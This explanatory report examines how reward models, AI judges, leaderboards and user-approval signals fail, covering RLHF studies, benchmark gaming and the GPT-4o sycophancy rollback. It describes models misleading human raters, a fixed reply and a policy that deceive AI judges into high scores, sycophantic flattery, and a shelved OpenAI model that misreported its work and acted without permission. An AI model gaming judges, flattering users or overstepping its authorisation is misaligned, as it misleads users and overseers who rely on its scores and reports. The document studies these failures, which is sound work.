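*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF made models better at convincing people but no better at the two tasks tested. The tasks were programming problems and questions about stories, and a program could determine the correct answers to both. People judged answers from before and after training in a limited time, for example 3 to 10 minutes, according to the conference abstract. The researchers compared how often answers were correct with how often people approved of them.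 They also measured how often people approved of wrong answers, using only questions that both versions of the model had got wrong, so that a change in accuracy could not distort the comparison.

If this is what ordinary RLHF does, a rising approval rate on hard tasks could mean that raters are making more mistakes. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the training was ordinary. They examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the story task, the code cut the stories so short that the policy usually could not have known the answer. The reward model saw only the question, the possible answers and the policy's argument, not the story, so the policy could do little except guess and argue persuasively. When they ran the original code themselves, the policy ended up choosing the same letter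 about 98 percent of the time.

They then repeated one of the story experiments with the full text available, a newer model and prompts that let it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they removed the full text but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains a large part of the difference, and the newer model or the prompts explain some of the rest.

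The original researchers replied that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it. The second point has some merit, since real raters do skip long documents. But a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a story would normally include the story in the model's input. The experiment is better evidence about RLHF with badly informed models and judges than about RLHF in general.

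The critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human judges, and they reran only one of the story experiments. In the programming task, they found a less severe problem: the code had cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions. They didn't test how much of the result this explains. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but how strongly that incentive acts in a well-built system remains open. The original design is still a good way to find out, because it measures both correctness and approval on the same answers, while a win rate measures only approval.

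## Chat leaderboards and AI judges

Human raters need time to compare answers, and a developer testing several new versions of a chatbot can't always wait for them. Many developers therefore use AI judges instead. An AI judge typically reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use these judges both to supply the reward during training and to grade the finished model, often using the same judge or closely related models for both.

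### How AI judges produce a win rate

Two popular benchmarks of this kind are AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. For each one, the judge, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, chooses between the tested model's answer and a reference answer. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the tested model wins. The same version of GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, so one of the two answers is always the judge's own. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate that adjusts for this.

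Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes how the judge first writes its own answer to each prompt, then reasons step by step and compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's on a five-point scale. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so the judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A statistical model turns the 1,000 judgements into a win rate. The original judge and baseline were both versions of GPT-4.

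There are good reasons to use AI judges. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a new model can take weeks or months to collect enough votes on Chatbot Arena, whereas an AI judge is cheap and its rankings resemble people's. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a rank correlation of 0.967 between Arena-Hard's results and human votes on hard prompts.

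Feuer and colleagues found a lower correlation between the two rankings, 0.81, among eight leading models. They also compared both rankings with HELM and LiveBench, two large collections of questions with known answers. The human-vote ranking had correlations of 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, while Arena-Hard had 0.40 and 0.51. Eight models are too few to prove much, but in this sample the human votes matched the models' accuracy more closely than the AI judge did.

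As with premature heartbeats and deaths, developers can't predict from a high correlation among existing models what will happen once they train a model to score well with the judge.

### Judges that grade their own students

Developers commonly had GPT-4 write answers for smaller models to imitate, label which of two answers was better, and grade the results. According to Li and colleagues, developers used the most advanced models for both training data and evaluation because they wanted the best quality in each.

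AI judges are still used in both training and evaluation. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* describes models that improve by training on their own judgments, which they make with the help of reference answers. One small model scored 73.1 percent on AlpacaEval and 58.7 percent on Arena-Hard, both of which also use AI judges. These scores are good evidence that the training produced answers that AI judges rate highly.

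Li and colleagues use the term preference leakage for the inflated score that a model gets when its judge is related to the model that supplied its training data. To measure it, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another on the two benchmarks. For students i and j and their teachers, the leakage score is

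½ × [(W(i,i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j,j) − A(j)) / A(j)]

where W(i,i) is the win rate that student i gets from its own teacher, and A(i) is the average of the win rates that it gets from the two teachers. If the students are equally good and both teachers are fair, the score is zero. If each teacher picks its own student 62 percent of the time, the score is 24 percent.

| Teachers who also judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
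| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row could mean that GPT-4o and Llama judged fairly, or that they have similar preferences. The leakage score compares judges with each other, so it can't detect an error they share.

These students had imitated their teachers' answers. GPT-4o and Gemini were also tested when they only labelled which of two answers was better, which is closer to how a reward model learns. The bias was then much smaller, with a score of 5.2 percent, equivalent to each judge picking its own student about 53 percent of the time. But the students had a single round of training on fixed pairs of answers. A policy that keeps writing new answers and receiving scores for them has many more chances to learn which answers the judge scores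 highly.

Using a different judge model from the same company helped only partly. The score was 8.9 percent when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8 percent with older judges from the two companies.

Much of the leakage seems to come from style. The judges could hardly recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small classifier correctly identified a student's teacher 82 percent of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Arena, the organisation that now runs Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that AI judges also favour their own answers, preferring them 70 percent more often than people do.

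### What the judges overlook

Zheng and colleagues tested the benchmarks with a program that gives the same reply to every question. A person would never prefer such a reply to a real answer. Texts that praised themselves won less than 1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, but a text laid out to look like part of the judge's own form interfered with the judging and scored 76.8 percent after the correction for length. An automatic search for a better opening, which never used the benchmark's questions, raised this to 86.5 percent. The best verified entry from a real model at the time had 57.5 percent.

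The fixed reply also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the best real model. On AlpacaEval, its win rate was 76.9 percent before the length correction, which added nearly ten points because the reply was short.

This attack shows how large a false gain can be, but because it was deliberate, it doesn't show that high scores on these benchmarks are usually false. Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever the judge scores highly, so a training run could find a similar weakness without anyone intending it.

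Feuer and colleagues studied more ordinary errors. They altered the answers of a model that did well on Arena-Hard and had a judge grade the altered versions. Changing one important fact in every answer reduced the score by 13 percent. Making the answers concise reduced it by 63 percent, and making them sarcastic by 96 percent. The researchers used GPT-4o mini as the judge in this test to save money, and a stronger judge might have lowered the score more for the false facts.

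Four judges also rated answers overall and for style, correctness and other qualities. Across models, the style ratings had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall ratings, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. Each judge gave all its ratings together, so a good overall impression may have raised the style rating instead of the other way round.

It matters more to developers whether a gain with the judge carries over to other measures. Feuer and colleagues compared three models before and after a second stage of training on preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback. They measured knowledge, instruction following and safety with 19 existing benchmarks that have known answers.

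| Model's first-stage data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

All three models scored higher with the judge but lost some knowledge. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. Feuer and colleagues conclude in their abstract that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. That is slightly too strong, since the model with the largest gain on Arena-Hard also became clearly safer. Preference training is also not mainly a way to teach facts, so a small loss of knowledge may be acceptable in exchange for clearer answers. But they note that papers reporting little except judges' scores often claim better reasoning or accuracy,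 and these results give little support to such claims.

### A stronger judge confirms a false gain

A natural precaution is to check the training judge with a stronger one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They followed the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for reward models, treating one model's scores as the truth. This gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model that reasons before it answers. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scores. They then used the smaller judges to train policies, and had the gold judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

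Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their thinking first. They learned by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning, and then by earning a reward for matching its score:

reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

Here s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is the smaller judge's. A judge that is wrong by 3 points earns 0.89, and one that is wrong by 9 points earns nothing.

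On ordinary answers, reasoning and non-reasoning judges looked about equally good. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, and the two main reasoning judges scored 85.9 and 89.3.

The policies trained by non-reasoning judges over-optimised in the familiar way. Most eventually got the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's score rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented it. A developer watching the gold judge's scores in these runs would have known that something was wrong.

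The policies trained by the two main reasoning judges scored well with both judges. The gold judge's scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply. The researchers then inspected about 100 outputs from a policy built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The policy consistently ignored what users asked and produced text that deceived the judges into giving a useless answer a high score.

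The policy also deceived a third judge, GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to judge the creative writing section of the newer version of Arena-Hard, where it compared pairs of answers to a different set of prompts. The policy won 89.6 percent of comparisons against the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among the models that Liu and colleagues list, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4 percent, while DeepSeek R1 scored 89.2 percent. The policy scored lower on the section of hard prompts, at 39.1 percent. But a version trained by a judge that compares pairs reached 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8 percent.

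Policies built on two other small models didn't reach this level on Arena-Hard, so the result depends partly on the starting model. The gold judge's instructions included rules against manipulative answers, because such answers had appeared in early trials. Liu and colleagues later added rules aimed at this particular trick, but the gold judge still missed it.

One comparison suggests why the gold judge's scores didn't reveal the problem. The researchers also trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's written reasoning. For judges with 4 billion parameters, agreement with the gold judge was almost the same, 85.1 instead of 85.9. But the policies trained against these judges again got high scores from the training judge and low ones from the gold judge.

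Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning makes a training judge more effective, which is true if the aim is a high score from the gold judge. But the result could also have arisen because a judge that learns to reason like the gold judge learns its errors too. A policy that learns to exploit those errors in the training judge can then exploit them in the gold judge. In the model of 16 answers, the errors of the two scores would then be strongly correlated, so agreement between them would no longer be good evidence of quality.

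GPT-4.1 was less closely related to the gold judge, though OpenAI made both. The researchers chose it over Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default judge, because GPT-4.1 has clearer versioning and gives more stable results. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have detected the deception. Reading ten of the answers would have been a better check than any of the three judges, because it would have revealed the deception.

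### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, asks the public instead. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site doesn't simply count wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π such that

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

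If model A is twice as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C, then A should win six out of seven comparisons with C, even if the two have never been compared directly. The site publishes the strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time.

OpenAI's summarisation project trained its reward model with the same formula, where r is the logarithm of π. The reward model scores each answer separately, while the leaderboard gives each chatbot one score for all its answers. Both scores are used to predict which answer people will choose.

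The votes are still a much better check on a model trained by AI judges than another AI judge would be. People would not have voted for the fixed reply or for a policy that had stopped answering questions. Visitors also bring new prompts, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare for the test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models. It found that some companies tested many unreleased versions on the site and published only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

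Choosing the best of many scores also selects for luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which got 1,069 and 1,052 points, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is right, but a company can exploit this noise by choosing the higher score. If the confidence intervals are 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

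The two sides disagree about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. The objection to the simulation is sound. New votes do remove the effect of luck, but not by the day of release, when a high ranking gets the most publicity.

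Companies can also train models on the site's votes and prompts. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. To estimate how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, taking 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples from the site. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 percent. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, showed no sign of a general improvement, with scores of 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent.

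LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so it can't show how the data would affect a model's ranking on the site. This criticism is fair, but it also weakens the main argument for trusting Arena-Hard, which was its high correlation with the human votes. If that correlation can break down for models trained on the site's data, developers of those models can't use Arena-Hard in place of the votes.

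### The Llama 4 episode and the rules since

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. A version of one model, Maverick, ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the version they could download lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the site. The site's operators published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, which showed longer answers with more formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

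LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its version of Llama 4 Maverick was customised "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta had labelled the model experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. When LMArena added the public version, it came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

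Unlike the deceived AI judges, visitors really did prefer the experimental version's answers when they saw them next to another model's. The ranking misled people because it was for a model they couldn't download. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so style may not explain the whole drop.

The operators have since closed that loophole. Under a September 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release. Arena (2026), as the organisation now calls itself, also requires companies that get a score before release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If it differs, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Companies may still test several versions privately and receive conversation data from those tests. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit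 on the number of versions and for the publication of every score.

These rules deal with luck and mismatched versions, but they allow companies to tune a model to the voters' taste. In a reply to Singh and colleagues, quoted by The Decoder, the operators say it is "a positive thing" if testing and data help companies optimise for the preferences of millions of people. That is a framing claim, and it is more plausible than the claim that a model should please GPT-4, because the voters choose their own questions and many of them can tell which answer helped.

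A leaderboard vote records which of two answers someone liked at the time, and voters often check neither. They also aren't typical users. Singh and colleagues say developers are overrepresented among them, and cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

Arena itself has added other measures. In July 2026 it introduced a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records another in June for agents, which carry out tasks with several steps. It also uses behaviour, such as whether people download the files an agent produces. Since October an AI judge has decided which failed commands were the agent's fault, so some of the errors AI judges make may affect the new scores.

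Arena has also used its votes as a reward. In October 2026 it reported training an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, with five million of those votes and a set of explicit criteria. The model rose to second place on Arena's own live leaderboard for images. This ranking is good evidence that visitors prefer the model's pictures, but it can't measure anything visitors tend to overlook, because the reward and the leaderboard both depend on what they notice.

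## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI can collect far more votes than any leaderboard, because ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer, and about 500 million people were using the chatbot every week in April 2025. That month OpenAI used these clicks in the reward for an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. It also counted the clicks when it tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. After the full release, people complained that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

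### What OpenAI rewarded

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes how the company trained the update and decided to release it. For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training separately and then combines them. The reward combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

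The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to ChatGPT's memory and fresher training data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It does not say how heavily it weighted each signal, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can reply candidly or flatter the user.

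| Answer | Older signals | Thumbs signal | Total with 10% weight on thumbs | Total with 40% weight on thumbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candid | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall than the candid one once the thumbs signal has more than about 29 percent of the weight, even though the older signals still score the candid answer higher. An A/B test that counts thumbs would favour the flattering answer whatever weights OpenAI had used in training.

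### Four checks before launch

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking to the model, known inside the company as "vibe checks" | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no obstacle |
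| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, though the Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the launch process. The company also had tests for hallucination and deception, which it used mainly to track progress, not to block a release.

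The thumbs ratings in the A/B test came from new conversations, but they were the same kind of score as the new reward. The side-by-side preferences were a different kind of score, but they also came from ChatGPT's users. Usage was less directly tied to the reward because it depends on what people do later, but people who enjoy flattery may also come back more often.

OpenAI says it had to choose between the good results and the testers' impressions, and that it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. Of the measures it had, those signals were the closest to the new reward.

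The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account of the choice, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. One version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

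Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The two accounts may describe different people or different stages of testing, but the difference matters for judging the decision, because it is easier to excuse overruling a vague sense that something is off than overruling a team that has identified the problem.

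The accounts also differ on the rollback. OpenAI said it had restored a version with more balanced responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG and dating from late March, was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The thumbs signal in the April update therefore probably made an existing problem worse.

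### Two explanations

OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If the Times reporting is right, measuring over a somewhat longer period would not have helped, since HH also did better on daily return. Only a test lasting months could have shown whether users would tire of the flattery.

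In its account of 2 May, OpenAI blamed the weakened primary reward and the lack of a sycophancy evaluation. The employees similarly told the Times that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked when training HH. Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. He rejects the suspicion that OpenAI wanted a flattering chatbot and had merely been caught.

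Another explanation is self-validation, in which users' approval went into the reward and then seemed to confirm that the update was good. This fits the A/B test well, since a liking for flattery would have raised both the reward and the test results. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain of the result.

Judging the update by the measure it was trained on doesn't fully explain the failure. The offline evaluations also looked good, and they didn't rely on user votes. OpenAI says they missed the problem because they didn't test for sycophancy. The company's expert testers provided an independent check that worked. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, says the biggest miss was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers.

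These explanations are compatible because they explain different parts of the failure. The weakened primary reward accounts for the flattery. The missing evaluation and the overlap account for the favourable results. The overlap also made those results more persuasive than they should have been, because OpenAI could read the A/B test as a separate reason to launch when much of it may have repeated what the model had already learned from the thumbs signal. Outsiders can't work out how much without the weights and the A/B figures.

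Lambert has some sympathy for the people who decided to release the update. They had perhaps hundreds of measurements in the model's favour and a few uneasy colleagues, and new models often seem odd at first. A company that stopped every release on a vague objection would release very little. But the testers had talked to the model at length, and it had been trained with a new reward based on user approval, which was a good reason to trust the testers more than usual and the approval figures less.

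### Why approval favours agreement

Lambert quotes John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the over-optimisation curves, who suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT mostly judged replies to other people's prompts, so they had little reason to enjoy praise for somebody else's business plan. Users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating replies to their own prompts, so any flattery is directed at them.

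Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training turns such a preference into behaviour. They define sycophancy as the rate at which a model endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied. For a reward with a drift penalty, as in OpenAI's summarisation project, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is again the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Sycophancy rises exactly when, among the starting model's answers, agreeing with the false belief has a positive covariance with exp(r / β).

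Suppose the starting model endorses a false belief 20 percent of the time, and agreeing always scores one point more than correcting the user. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 40 percent of the time. With β = 0.5, which allows more drift from the starting model, it agrees 65 percent of the time. If the starting model knows the subject well and agrees only 1 percent of the time, the rate rises to 2.7 percent with β = 1 and 6.9 percent with β = 0.5. The same bias in the reward therefore does the most damage where the starting model is unsure. Personal advice is probably such an area, because it often has no clear right answer.

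Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement are common, and behaviour drifted in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. To apply it, a developer would need a way to recognise agreement, which the thumbs data don't provide.

### What the A/B test got right

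The users in OpenAI's A/B test apparently liked HH. As with watch time on YouTube, random assignment makes it likely that the new version caused the difference between the groups. The complaints after the launch don't refute this, because they came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. When one of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Someone who hopes to open a café might have given that answer a thumbs-up. Lambert wonders whether the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

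Later events suggest that users' liking extended beyond one test. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many users complained of losing the rapport they had built with GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

People can like a chatbot's advice and still be worse off for taking it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments similar to OpenAI's A/B test that also measured other outcomes. In one experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. In another, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute described in writing, in which an online community had judged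 them to be in the wrong, and read a single reply.

| Outcome | Written dispute: approving compared with disapproving | Live chat: approving compared with disapproving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

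OpenAI's test used measures like those in the top two rows, where the approving model scored higher. The lower rows show an effect on the user's judgement that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and return visits don't measure. Participants called the approving model objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, so they could hardly have corrected their ratings for flattery.

In the live chat, the alternative to the approving model was one told to find the user's behaviour unacceptable, which makes the comparison harsher than the one OpenAI faced. Some people presumably preferred the approving model because the other one kept blaming them, and they might have preferred a balanced model to both. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the live conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The written disputes are stronger evidence on that point. Both experiments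 recorded only people's intentions, not what they did afterwards.

Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did. The version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, before the April update. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the final study, published in Science with 2,405 participants, put the figure at 49 percent. A more neutral tone did not reduce the effect on users, so removing the gushing language would not be enough.

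### Sycophancy becomes a reward too

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations and, for some models, a trial in which volunteers would give feedback.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), contains the first results. On fixed conversations chosen because they might draw a bad response, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better, and the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users.

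OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the measure used to judge the model again overlapped with its training reward. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced both scores. If it did, flattery too subtle for the grader to detect would improve the results without improving the model. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises this as a longer-term concern but accepts that even making such blatant flattery subtler was a large improvement.

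Some outside evidence agrees with OpenAI's figures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns in long conversations. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found significant improvement in responses to simulated mental health crises. These tests covered situations where sycophancy can do the most harm, though they didn't measure it directly. For an update to GPT-5 in October 2025, OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance, though AI judges still did the grading.

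The commercial reason to please users remained. According to four employees in the Times report, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One of the company's goals was to increase daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A spokesperson said that OpenAI looks at whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Social platforms make the same revealed-preference argument.

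### The model that OpenAI held back

By September 2026, OpenAI's most capable models had to pass alignment evaluations before they could be used even inside the company, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These evaluations test whether a model respects its limits and its users' intentions. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to clarify which of the evaluations it had built after training, which helps readers judge how closely the tests resemble the reward. The revised card also warns that a model may recognise when it is being tested, and that finding no failures doesn't prove the model is reliable.

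OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, as CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's original report, explains that the model was less honest than its predecessors about what it had and hadn't done and more often went ahead without the user's permission, though it was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within authorised limits and avoiding laziness.

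GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have done better on a count of finished tasks, much as HH did on a count of thumbs, but this time OpenAI based its decision on a different measure. It had more to go on than in 2025, because the objection came from alignment tests as well as testers' impressions. It was also under more pressure. That summer its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity test. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The lessons of the GPT-4o episode therefore can't alone explain the decision. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that this slows its releases.

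## Medical and science answers trained on rubrics

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not what was good about it. A rubric sets that out in advance. It is a checklist for one particular question, with a weight for each item. A language model called the verifier reads an answer and ticks the items it meets. The reward is the ticked share of the total weight:

reward = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k

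where w_k is the weight of item k, and g_k is 1 if the verifier ticks it and 0 if not. Developers use rubrics in fields such as medicine, where a good answer can take many forms and a program can't check it as it would check a number in mathematics.

Suppose someone writes that they hit their head yesterday and now keep vomiting. A two-sentence answer tells them to go to an emergency department now and get someone else to drive. A full-page answer suggests seeing a doctor if the vomiting continues.

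| Item | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says to get emergency care now | 4 | Yes | No |
| Says that someone else should drive | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the likely cause | 3 | No | Yes |
| Lists other danger signs | 2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 6/11 = 0.55 | 7/11 = 0.64 |

The long answer scores higher, although it lacks the most important advice. The verifier might also wrongly count "see a doctor if the vomiting continues" as emergency care and give it full marks. The rubric itself is also flawed because no item mentions doses, so even a perfect verifier would not lower the long answer's score if it recommended a dangerous dose of a painkiller.

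The best-known medical rubrics belong to OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 rubric items, some of which subtract points for undesirable content, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases about whether an answer met an item, mostly on borderline answers. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

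In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model using rubrics that stronger models wrote from reference answers. One item, for a patient with dangerously acidic blood, requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.

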